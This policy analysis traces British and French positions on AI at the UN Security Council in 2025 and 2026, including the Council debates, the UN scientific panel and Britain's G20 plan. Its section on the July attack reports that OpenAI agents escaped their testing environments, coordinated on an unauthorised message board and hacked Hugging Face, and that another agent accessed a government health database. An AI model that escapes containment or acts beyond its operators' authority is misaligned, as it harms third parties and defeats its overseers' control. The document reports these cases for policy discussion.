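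Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, the second briefer, came closest to addressing it. She said that sound procedures for retiring AI systems could reduce the risk of diversion, and warned about armed groups obtaining sensitive technology. She also suggested that the Council hold a yearly session to assess developments in AI and what they meant for peace and security.

### France and Britain in April

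France's deputy ambassador began with the Paris summit, which had launched Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI that aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. France wanted the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue on AI set up quickly, and expected the Council's work to benefit from them. On weapons, the deputy ambassador cited the Paris declaration, endorsed by 27 states, and otherwise relied on the expert group in Geneva.

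That left the Council with the two tasks France had suggested in December, peacekeeping and monitoring embargoes. France now said more firmly that the Council "must contribute" to AI governance within its mandate, but the contribution it proposed had hardly changed.

The British delegate did not mention the Paris summit, but delegates from the other four permanent members all did. The Chinese delegate said that China had attended, the American delegate cited Vice President Vance's speech there, and the Russian delegate attacked the summit. Britain had refused to sign the summit's statement two months earlier, which may explain the omission, but the British delegate did not mention Bletchley either.

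The British statement did mention the International AI Safety Report, which Kariuki had left out in December. The delegate was proud of Britain's role in commissioning it, and said that such initiatives "lay the foundations for discussions in the UN". British diplomats wanted work done outside the UN to inform debate inside it, and this was about as directly as they said so in the Council's meetings on AI.

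Most of the speech was about practical help. Britain was still writing its paper on AI in peacekeeping. It had also supported a new method for monitoring hate speech on social media, developed with the UN office for the prevention of genocide. The delegate wanted cybersecurity to be a core requirement throughout an AI system's life. He or she did not ask the Council to do anything and did not address diversion.

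Russia's delegate called it "unacceptable to refer to the Paris AI summit", describing it as a closed event that most developing countries were not invited to. That description is hard to reconcile with the attendance, since participants came from more than 100 countries. The delegate's claim that half of the states there had declined to sign the final statement is more plausible, since about sixty signed.

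Russia's other objections did more damage to the French plan. Its delegate said that AI was not directly related to international peace and security and that the Council lacked the expertise to discuss it. The delegate also called the link between AI and peacekeeping artificial, and this link was the main AI topic France wanted the Council to consider. In Russia's view, peacekeepers who face hostile rumours should explain their mandate to local people on radio and television, which software cannot do for them.

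The meeting produced no agreed text. Greece said in a later submission to the Secretary-General that it had provided "valuable insights" into how the UN could contribute.

### South Korea's open debate

South Korea held a much larger meeting on AI during its presidency in September. It had planned a briefing, according to Security Council Report's forecast for the month, but then chose an open debate, the Council's first on AI. President Lee Jae Myung chaired it on 24 September, when many other leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. So many governments asked to speak that the debate was in its third day when Turkey's deputy foreign minister spoke, according to his remarks in the United Nations transcript.

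The high-level open debate was the Council's third formal meeting on AI. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described members as broadly agreed on how AI might help or harm peace, but divided on whether the Council was the right forum for addressing AI.

South Korea's ambassador, Cha (2025), attached a concept note to *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*. In it, South Korean diplomats argued that the Council had a "distinct role" wherever AI touched its responsibilities, and thought it could draw attention to risks that fell outside other UN processes. One of their four questions was how the Council could reinforce existing initiatives, at the UN and elsewhere. That question gave Britain and France an opening to say what they wanted the Council to do for the summits.

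In the note, the South Koreans mentioned their own Seoul summit but not Bletchley or Paris. They wanted an exchange of views and did not announce any text for adoption.

### Bengio before the Council

South Korea, which like Britain had hosted an AI summit, invited Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the International AI Safety Report, to brief the Council by video link. Because Britain did not invite him, the briefing is little evidence of what Britain wanted at the Council.

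Bengio's full briefing is in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate. He told members that if recent trends continued, AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. He said companies were starting to use AI in their AI research, which might speed up progress, and that scientists still did not know how to build systems that would reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people.

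He then described the report, the work of more than 100 experts, and picked out three of its risks as relevant to the Council:

- Concentration of power: a few companies, countries or individuals could gain an economic, political or military advantage over everyone else.
- Malicious use: AI could make it easier to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and spread persuasive falsehoods.
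- Misalignment: AI systems might act against the intentions of the people who built them and, at the extreme, escape human control for good.

He said governments should plan for that last possibility even if it was unlikely. He also stressed that the technology's future was uncertain and that very good outcomes were possible.

The proposals in the second half of the briefing were his own, not the report's. He asked for far more research into safe AI and mentioned LawZero, the non-profit he had founded for that purpose. He supported an appeal by more than 200 people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, for international "red lines" against unacceptable uses and risks. He also wanted governments to invest in verification, the technical means of checking that other countries are keeping an agreement. He argued that countries that do not trust each other would need it for AI,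 as they had for nuclear weapons.

None of the fifteen members took up verification, the part of the briefing closest to the Council's normal business, which includes nuclear proliferation. Panama's foreign minister asked the Council to promote independent audits of AI systems, a related idea but one aimed more at companies than at other states. Slovenia's president agreed with Bengio about transparency, and Lammy mentioned Bengio in connection with the British secretariat. No member proposed that the Council receive Bengio's report regularly or act on its findings.

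The American representative, Michael Kratsios, dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation that hindered progress. Nine months earlier the Council had heard much the same from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio. The two scientists were partly talking about different things, since LeCun had discussed current systems and Bengio mostly future ones. But each presidency had chosen its experts, and the Council had no scientific advisers of its own to help members assess what they heard. Yi Zeng's proposed working group, which the Council did not take up in 2023, would have been one way to address this.

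Bengio described his mandate as coming from thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, and did not mention Bletchley. Lammy, speaking a little later in the debate, made the report sound more British.

### Lammy on superintelligence

Britain sent its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, who had been Foreign Secretary until earlier that month. He reminded members that Britain had first brought AI to the Council two years before, and said AI's capabilities had grown exponentially since then. In his speech, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, he said that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, was "on the horizon". He expected it to be able to "operate, coordinate, and act on our behalf".

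The dangers he listed were similar to those raised at the summits and in Britain's 2023 concept note. He warned that AI might give hostile groups easy access to new chemical and biological weapons, spread disinformation on a huge scale, and lead governments to miscalculate or escalate a conflict unintentionally. This was a marked return to the risks of frontier AI after Kariuki's speech in December.

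His answer to these dangers was "resilience", which he explained as learning to use AI tools and "embedding them safely in society". Britain would contribute through its AI Security Institute, which he said had more dedicated researchers than any other, and through the International AI Safety Report, "with its secretariat based in the UK".

If superintelligence is coming and biological weapons may become easy to make, the Council would seem to have work to do, but Lammy did not say what. He could have offered members a yearly briefing from the institute's scientists, or asked how the Council would respond if a terrorist group obtained a dangerous model. He spoke of acting together "here at the United Nations" and welcomed the Secretary-General's recent report on military AI. Like Cleverly in 2023, he did not mention autonomous weapons.

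He also did not name any of the summits, although both contributions he offered had come out of Bletchley. He may have thought that institutions made a better case for Britain than a meeting held two years earlier. Praising the summits would also have raised the awkward matter of the Paris statement.

In the debate, France, China and Russia all welcomed the General Assembly's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Lammy promoted a scientific report run from London but didn't mention the UN panel, which might soon be doing similar work. His silence doesn't amount to opposition, since Britain had welcomed efforts under the Global Digital Compact in April. But he didn't tell the Council how the two assessments would fit together.

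### The French speech

France, the most recent summit host, sent a diplomat, who began by listing French contributions to AI governance: the Global Partnership on AI, the EU's AI law, the Global Digital Compact and the Paris summit, which the diplomat credited with launching Current AI. Near the end, the diplomat mentioned the summit again while saying that AI should be trustworthy, inclusive and environmentally sustainable. The speech did not mention Bletchley or Seoul.

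The rest of the speech, which the UN transcript gives in English interpretation, was based on three principles. The first was that AI should make UN action more effective. France supported using AI for planning, training, early warning of conflicts and the protection of civilians. It cited Unite Aware, a platform that helps UN missions make decisions, and early-warning systems in Africa as examples.

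The second principle was that the use of AI in peace and security must be open to regulation. The diplomat was again worried about cyberattacks and disinformation that endangers peacekeepers. On weapons, France agreed with Guterres that no system operating without human control should ever make life-or-death decisions. Guterres had just repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026, but France wanted the expert group in Geneva to continue its work beyond that year.

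Denmark's delegate mentioned the Paris declaration on weapons, which Denmark had signed. France did not, although it had raised the declaration in April. Greece's prime minister counted the Paris summit among the events that had helped develop norms for AI, and India, which would host the next summit, recalled Prime Minister Modi's remarks in Paris (George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*).

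The last principle was inclusive governance. France repeated its December warning about rival sets of rules. It wanted a common system based on international law, so it wanted the UN panel and dialogue to start quickly. It did not suggest that either the next AI summit or the Council should build this system.

The diplomat turned to the Council only after that. France, like several of its partners, thought the Council had "a specific role to play". The diplomat said it should act consistently with other processes, "at the United Nations or elsewhere", and add something of value on conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding.

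This division of work was clearer than anything Britain had offered. The General Assembly's new bodies would deal with governance in general, the Geneva group with autonomous weapons, and the Council with peace operations and conflict prevention. This suggests that France had a separate purpose in the Council, more than that it wanted to advertise its summit there. But France didn't say which body should deal with frontier risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, which doesn't clearly belong under peacekeeping.

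### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow would accept

Any of the other three permanent members could have blocked a text that Britain or France wanted from the Council, and their positions in September made agreement unlikely.

The American position had changed most since Blinken's proposal that the Council help enforce norms on AI. Kratsios, who directed science and technology policy in the Trump White House, told members, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He thought heavy regulation would stifle innovation and make AI more likely to serve tyranny. He promoted a programme to export American AI systems to allies and called on Council members to pursue prosperity and security through deals and diplomacy.

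This ruled out an enforcement role for as long as the administration held to it. It may also help explain Lammy's caution, since a British proposal for Council oversight of superintelligence would have meant a public argument with the United States and a probable veto. But in April the American delegate had encouraged peacekeeping missions to use AI for early warning and the protection of civilians, which was almost exactly what France wanted.

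China was the most welcoming of the three. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice-minister for foreign affairs, called the Council's role in AI governance "indispensable". He wanted the Council to explore AI in peacekeeping and to pay attention to misuse by terrorists and criminal networks, a danger British ministers had also raised. He also said AI must remain under human control.

But China wanted the UN to have the central role, not a group of invited governments. While expressing support, Ma also criticised "high fences around a small yard", a phrase for American limits on technology exports, and governments that stretched the idea of national security too far. A British text on frontier risks would have had to avoid suggesting that dangerous technology should be kept from China. Ma also promoted a new global organisation for cooperation on AI, which China had proposed that year.

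Russia objected to discussing AI in the Security Council. Its representative said it was hard to see how such a general topic fitted the Council's mandate, and complained of a "clear and unnatural overrepresentation of Western states" there. He said those states might use the Council to preserve their lead in technology and impose their rules on everyone else.

The complaint about numbers has some force. Britain, France, the United States, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia held six of the fifteen seats, well above the West's share of UN members, and three of the six are permanent. But Russia also has a permanent seat and a veto, which makes the complaint less persuasive.

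The Russian representative extended the argument to the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, which he called non-inclusive, and said their documents could not serve as a foundation for future work. He described them as summits on military AI, which is wrong about Bletchley and only partly right about Paris. His criticism that they were not inclusive fits Bletchley much better than Paris. Of the fifteen Council members, only Russia mentioned Bletchley by name in the debate. Lammy had already spoken, and the French diplomat, who spoke next, did not reply.

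The table sets out what each of the five permanent members said in September.

| Member | Role for the Council | New UN panel and dialogue | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None specified | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but praised the safety report |
| France | Conflict prevention, peacekeeping and peacebuilding | Wanted a rapid start | Cited Paris |
| United States | None specified, and no centralised control by any international body | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
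| China | "Indispensable", including on peacekeeping and misuse by terrorists | Welcomed | Not mentioned |
| Russia | Doubted that AI fits the mandate | Welcomed | Criticised Bletchley, Seoul and Paris |

At most, Britain and France could realistically have hoped for a text on AI in UN missions, perhaps with a line on international law. The United States and China both supported the use of AI in peacekeeping. Russia did not, but it had joined the consensus on Switzerland's statement about science in October 2024, so a cautious text might have been possible. There is no sign that Britain or France sought one in 2025.

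### Slovenia's request for regular briefings

Slovenia, an elected member, made the most concrete proposal of the debate. President Nataša Pirc Musar asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on developments in AI that affect international peace and security, so that the Council could recognise and address the risks. She also wanted the Council to include AI in its discussions of civilians, humanitarian aid and peace operations. Slovenia was willing to consider Council action, such as a statement that international law must guide decisions on AI.

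Slovenia had been working towards this for some months. In April its deputy ambassador pointed out that some Council committees already reviewed new technologies periodically, and suggested that the whole Council do the same.

Neither Britain nor France backed the request. Lammy spoke shortly after Pirc Musar, and the French diplomat spoke later in the debate, but neither mentioned it. France's "specific role" would be compatible with regular briefings, but it is not an endorsement of them. Somalia's president came closer to backing the request when he said the Council should support regular monitoring and assessment of AI threats.

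Silence in prepared speeches is weak evidence, but the idea was not new to either delegation. At the April meeting, which France helped to organise and where Britain spoke, Afina had proposed a yearly session. The idea was also easy to act on. A formal request to the Secretary-General would probably have needed a Council text, and so Russian consent or at least abstention, but Britain and France both hold the Council presidency regularly, and either could have used it to schedule a first briefing by itself. A briefing also would not have created the kind of central authority that Kratsios rejected.

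Lammy had more reason than most to support it. He had just told the Council that AI was changing at the speed of a lightning strike, and a body that discusses such a technology only when the country holding its presidency takes an interest will tend to fall behind. British officials may have preferred to keep expert assessment in the report run from London, wanted to avoid friction with Washington, or not considered the matter, and nothing Lammy said shows which explanation is right.

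Other governments asked for far more than Slovenia did. Greece's prime minister said the Council must "rise to govern the age of AI", as it had risen to the challenge of nuclear weapons. Poland's president, speaking as a guest, said the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce them. Britain, which had started the AI summits, and France, which had revived them, were among the more cautious speakers on what the Council should do.

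The debate ended without a resolution, a presidential statement or a decision to hold regular briefings. The UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, contains only speeches. Slovenia and South Korea both left the Council at the end of the year, so it lost the proposal's sponsor and the subject's most active promoter.

On 6 November the General Assembly's First Committee adopted a new resolution on military AI that South Korea had drafted with the Netherlands. Kayla Lee of the *Diplomacy Journal* linked the vote to the attention the Council debate had attracted, although the two countries had begun that work a year earlier.

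## British and French choices in 2026

Britain chaired the Security Council in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, and France chaired it in September, when world leaders gather in New York for the General Assembly. The United Nations lists the French ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, as Council president for September. Either government could have arranged a briefing on the dangers of frontier AI, but only France did.

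### Britain's month in the chair

February 2026 was an especially good time for Britain to raise AI in the Security Council again. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February, the General Assembly appointed the members of its own scientific panel soon afterwards, and the New Delhi summit opened in the middle of the month. A British minister could have invited Yoshua Bengio to present the report's findings to the Council just before the summit, as Britain had invited Clark and Zeng in 2023.

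*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, describes the French briefing in September as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. Britain had founded the summit series to deal with those risks.

This probably reflects British priorities that month more than any wish to keep the Council away from AI. A Council president can hold only a few events of its own, and several wars were already on the agenda. British diplomats also knew from Michael Kratsios's speech in September 2025 that Washington would resist anything resembling central control of AI. But France had the same warning and went ahead anyway.

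Macron attended the New Delhi summit for France, and David Lammy for Britain. Both countries endorsed the summit's declaration, as did the United States and China. A year earlier, Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration, partly because it found the text unclear on global governance. The New Delhi text settled little about governance either. The more obvious change was that Britain could now sign without taking a different position from the United States. That gives some support to those who suspected American influence behind the refusal in Paris, although the two texts differed in other ways.

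### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created its scientific panel and Global Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote, so Britain and France were part of the consensus. The panel has forty experts, no more than two of the same nationality, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chooses candidates from an open call and the Assembly appoints them. Each year the panel summarises the research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without recommending policies, and it can publish shorter briefs in between.

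The panel presents its yearly summary to the Global Dialogue, where every UN member can discuss it with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Assembly chose Geneva for the first session, in July 2026, and New York for the second. It also limited both bodies to civilian AI, which leaves military AI to the Council, the First Committee and the expert group on autonomous weapons.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the forty experts by 117 votes to 2. Britain and France did not join the United States and Paraguay in voting against them.

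The panel's work is close to that of the International AI Safety Report.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The governments at Bletchley, 2023 | The General Assembly, 2025 |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of advanced general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of civilian AI |
| Choice of experts | Britain chose the chair, and governments could nominate experts | The Secretary-General proposes forty members and the Assembly appoints them |
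| Timetable | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before a summit | A yearly summary for the Global Dialogue, with briefs in between |
| Secretariat | British government | United Nations |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The most important difference between the safety report and the panel is which governments can regard the result as their own. A government that was absent from Bletchley can say that the safety report belongs to a club with a British secretariat. It would find that harder to say about the panel, because it has a vote on the membership. The safety report has the advantage of a narrower subject, so it can focus mostly on dangerous capabilities, while the panel also has to cover AI's benefits and its effects on poorer countries.

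Bengio, whom Britain picked in 2023, now has a leading role in both assessments. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) identifies him as co-chair of the UN panel, which might have replaced his report. His dual role makes open conflict between the two assessments less likely, but it also makes it harder to explain why governments need both.

The summits therefore compete more with the General Assembly's panel and Dialogue than with the Security Council, which does not commission scientific assessments or gather promises from companies. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue brings governments together every year, which are two of the main things the summits do. A minister with time for one AI event a year could now attend the Dialogue instead of a summit.

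In 2023 Matt Clifford complained that the UN was slow. That complaint applies less to the panel, which had published a detailed account of a serious AI incident from July 2026 by the time the General Assembly opened in September. Unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, however, the panel still could not test a model itself.

Switzerland chose to announce the dates of the next summit at a UN meeting, so the summit organisers do not seem to treat the UN as an enemy.

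### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident involved a large group of autonomous AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) built by OpenAI. The agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated with each other on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation takes this description from the UN panel's brief.

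The attack gave France the kind of concrete case that Russia had found missing from Britain's 2023 concept note, because the agents had attacked another company without their operators ordering it. Russia could still reply that no state had attacked another, so the break-in was a matter for police and regulators. That argument became a little weaker on the day the Council met, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

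The British government reported the summer's incidents to Parliament before the Council discussed them. In *Artificial intelligence update*, on 7 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told MPs that agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's own testing body, the AI Security Institute, had each reported such incidents in their own work. The minister also said that, by the institute's measurements, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

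Yvette Cooper, then Foreign Secretary, had already called for international guardrails in early July. She urged governments to cooperate before the technology fell into the wrong hands (The National, 2026, *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns*), and warned them not to wait for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). The comparison brings to mind the Security Council, which has dealt with nuclear proliferation for decades, but by September it was France that had taken the subject there.

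### France's meeting in September

French officials may have settled on the AI meeting fairly late. On 9 September Bonnafont discussed his presidency at a New York think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations. Its event page, *France’s UN Security Council Presidency Priorities* (2026), lists Palestine and Ukraine but not AI. Five days later a French diplomatic source said that a Council meeting on AI was likely the following week, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). By mid-September Journal du Net's *Le Conseil de sécurité de l'ONU devrait se réunir la semaine prochaine* (2026) described AI as a priority that France was promoting at the UN. An event page is thin evidence of a late decision, however, and the French may simply have waited to confirm their speakers.

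France also chaired the G7 in 2026. China and Russia are not members, so a common text on AI should be easier to reach there. French diplomats' decision to use the Security Council as well suggests that they wanted China and Russia to take part in discussions on AI.

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting on 23 September. France argued that AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and named cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 it had not said which body should deal with such risks.

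The Paris statement had left out biological weapons and loss of control. Nineteen months later a French minister presided over a Security Council meeting on both, which was a considerable change of tone.

Barrot said that people's ability to understand, assess and control AI's risks must keep pace with its capabilities. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language article for the Xinhua news agency, 尚 and 谭 (2026) report that he urged states to write common rules within the UN framework, strengthen safeguards and create a global mechanism for governing AI. No speaker for France had asked for so much in the Council before. But the UN framework also includes the General Assembly, and as reported, Barrot did not assign the new mechanism to the Council.

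### The four briefers

France chose four speakers, and a French official named them to The Brussels Times (*AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026). Bengio went first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video link. The speakers included the heads of both the company whose agents had carried out the July attack and the company they had attacked.

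Another link to the Paris summit was Hugging Face, an American company with French founders, which had signed the summit's statement. South Korea had invited Bengio in 2025 as chair of the summits' report, but this time he spoke as co-chair of the UN panel. By presenting him in that role, France publicized the General Assembly's work more than the summits'.

Britain had invited a Chinese scientist in 2023, but all four of France's speakers worked in North America. France's selection did little to address China's complaints about exclusive clubs.

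Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes their proposals. The most common request was for better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio wanted governments to agree on what counts as an incident and to share a reporting system. Altman asked for rapid reporting and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other about new weaknesses. Amodei wanted governments to notify each other of incidents that matter for global security. Delangue went furthest and suggested requiring companies to publish full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Investigators could use these to see how agents had cooperated in an attack such as the one in July.

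Altman and Amodei also wanted common standards for testing frontier models. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could keep them safe and monitor them. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. Under licensing, governments would make the final judgement on that evidence instead of the companies.

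Unlike the others, Delangue worried most about unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source tools, which anyone can use and modify, and he warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions. His view was close to the French position in Paris. The objection is that attackers can also use open models and may need only one success, while defenders have to protect every system.

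Few of these proposals needed the Security Council, since technical bodies can define an incident or write a test. Amodei's narrowest idea suited the Council best. He suggested agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. The Council addressed a similar danger in 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could apply those duties to AI models in a new resolution, which no summit could do.

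### The responses of other Council members

Britain sent its new Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband. He said that governments must make sure AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must be better prepared for AI accidents. He also said that countries would get the full benefit of AI only once they had regulation in place. This was a firmer position than Lammy's in the Council a year earlier, when he recommended "resilience" and avoided the subject of regulation. Miliband's position put Britain close to France for the first time in these meetings. But in his reported remarks he spoke about what governments should do and proposed no task for the Council.

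The United States opposed the direction of the meeting. Kratsios said rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must stay in control of AI, but said each state should choose its own controls. He wanted any dialogue to be inclusive, consensual and between governments, which would give the companies no say. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to give development and security equal weight.

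These positions would have made an ambitious Council text almost impossible. Accounts of the briefing describe speeches and proposals rather than an agreed document, and a single briefing falls short of the regular series Slovenia had requested. France did at least bring the July attack to the Council's attention, about two months after it happened. Because France chose a briefing over an open debate, most UN members had no chance to answer Barrot's appeal for common rules.

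Council members were also due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years at a meeting on 11 September, the twenty-fifth anniversary of the 2001 attacks on the United States. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense negotiations over naming particular groups and over new wording on technology. Speakers were expected to cover militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. Britain had suggested in 2023 that the Council take account of AI in its existing work, and the terrorism statement was an opportunity to do so. If members argued over even this modest wording on technology, they would probably have found it harder to agree on a separate text on frontier AI.

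The Center on International Cooperation saw governments working on AI in three kinds of venue that week. Groups of like-minded countries were making their own plans, the United States and China had a narrow agreement on AI incidents, and the UN was running processes open to all. The US-China agreement is awkward for Britain and France because the two leading AI powers had begun to deal between themselves with incident reporting, the most popular idea at the French meeting.

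### Britain turns to the G20

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches to the General Assembly in 2026, compared with five in 2022. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had recently taken office, spoke there the evening before the French meeting. In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) accused Russia of an industrial campaign of disinformation against Britain and its allies, warned that AI would multiply the threat, and announced work on a National Centre for Information Defence. French diplomats had described the same danger to the Security Council since 2023.

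Burnham sought agreement on AI itself through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Its leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026). Burnham compared the challenge with the global financial crisis, when Britain had brought the leading economies together. He also announced a partnership with the United States on military AI and autonomous systems, although Trump rejects the idea of global AI rules through the G20, according to Stan (2026) in *'Rise to this moment'*.

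Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked in Parliament which governments Britain was talking to about international regulation of superintelligence. Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September, five days after the Council meeting. He cited the AI Security Institute and an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. Britain chairs the network, whose members include the United States, the EU and France. Lord Wood did not mention the UN or the AI summits, and he said existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI at the point of use, a much milder message than Miliband's in New York.

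The G20 plan became more specific on 30 November. Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" built around four guardrails:

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
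- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and would offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham had also questioned Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, about the pace of progress. The announcement includes no role for the Security Council, the UN panel or the AI summit in Geneva.

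The G20 has some advantages for Britain. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong to it, including Russia, which was not at Bletchley. Its chair serves for a year, compared with a month in the Council, and heads of government normally attend. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members. American opposition could stop a strong compact there, much as an American veto could stop a Council resolution.

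Guterres had recommended a different route six days earlier, in a Council debate on conflict resolution and new technology on 24 November. He asked countries to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods for evaluating and verifying its risks, and matching safeguards. He wanted them to do this through the panel and the Global Dialogue, and to work towards a system with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also told the Council that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons, and again asked for urgent negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons.

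Burnham and Guterres both wanted common standards, outside checks and companies that answer for what they build. Guterres would have all UN members work these out, while Burnham would start with a British draft and about twenty large economies. Britain's plan may also compete with the Geneva AI summit, which Britain helped to make possible, since that summit is in June 2027, five months before the Manchester meeting. Britain's turn to chair the Security Council should come round again in the first half of 2027.
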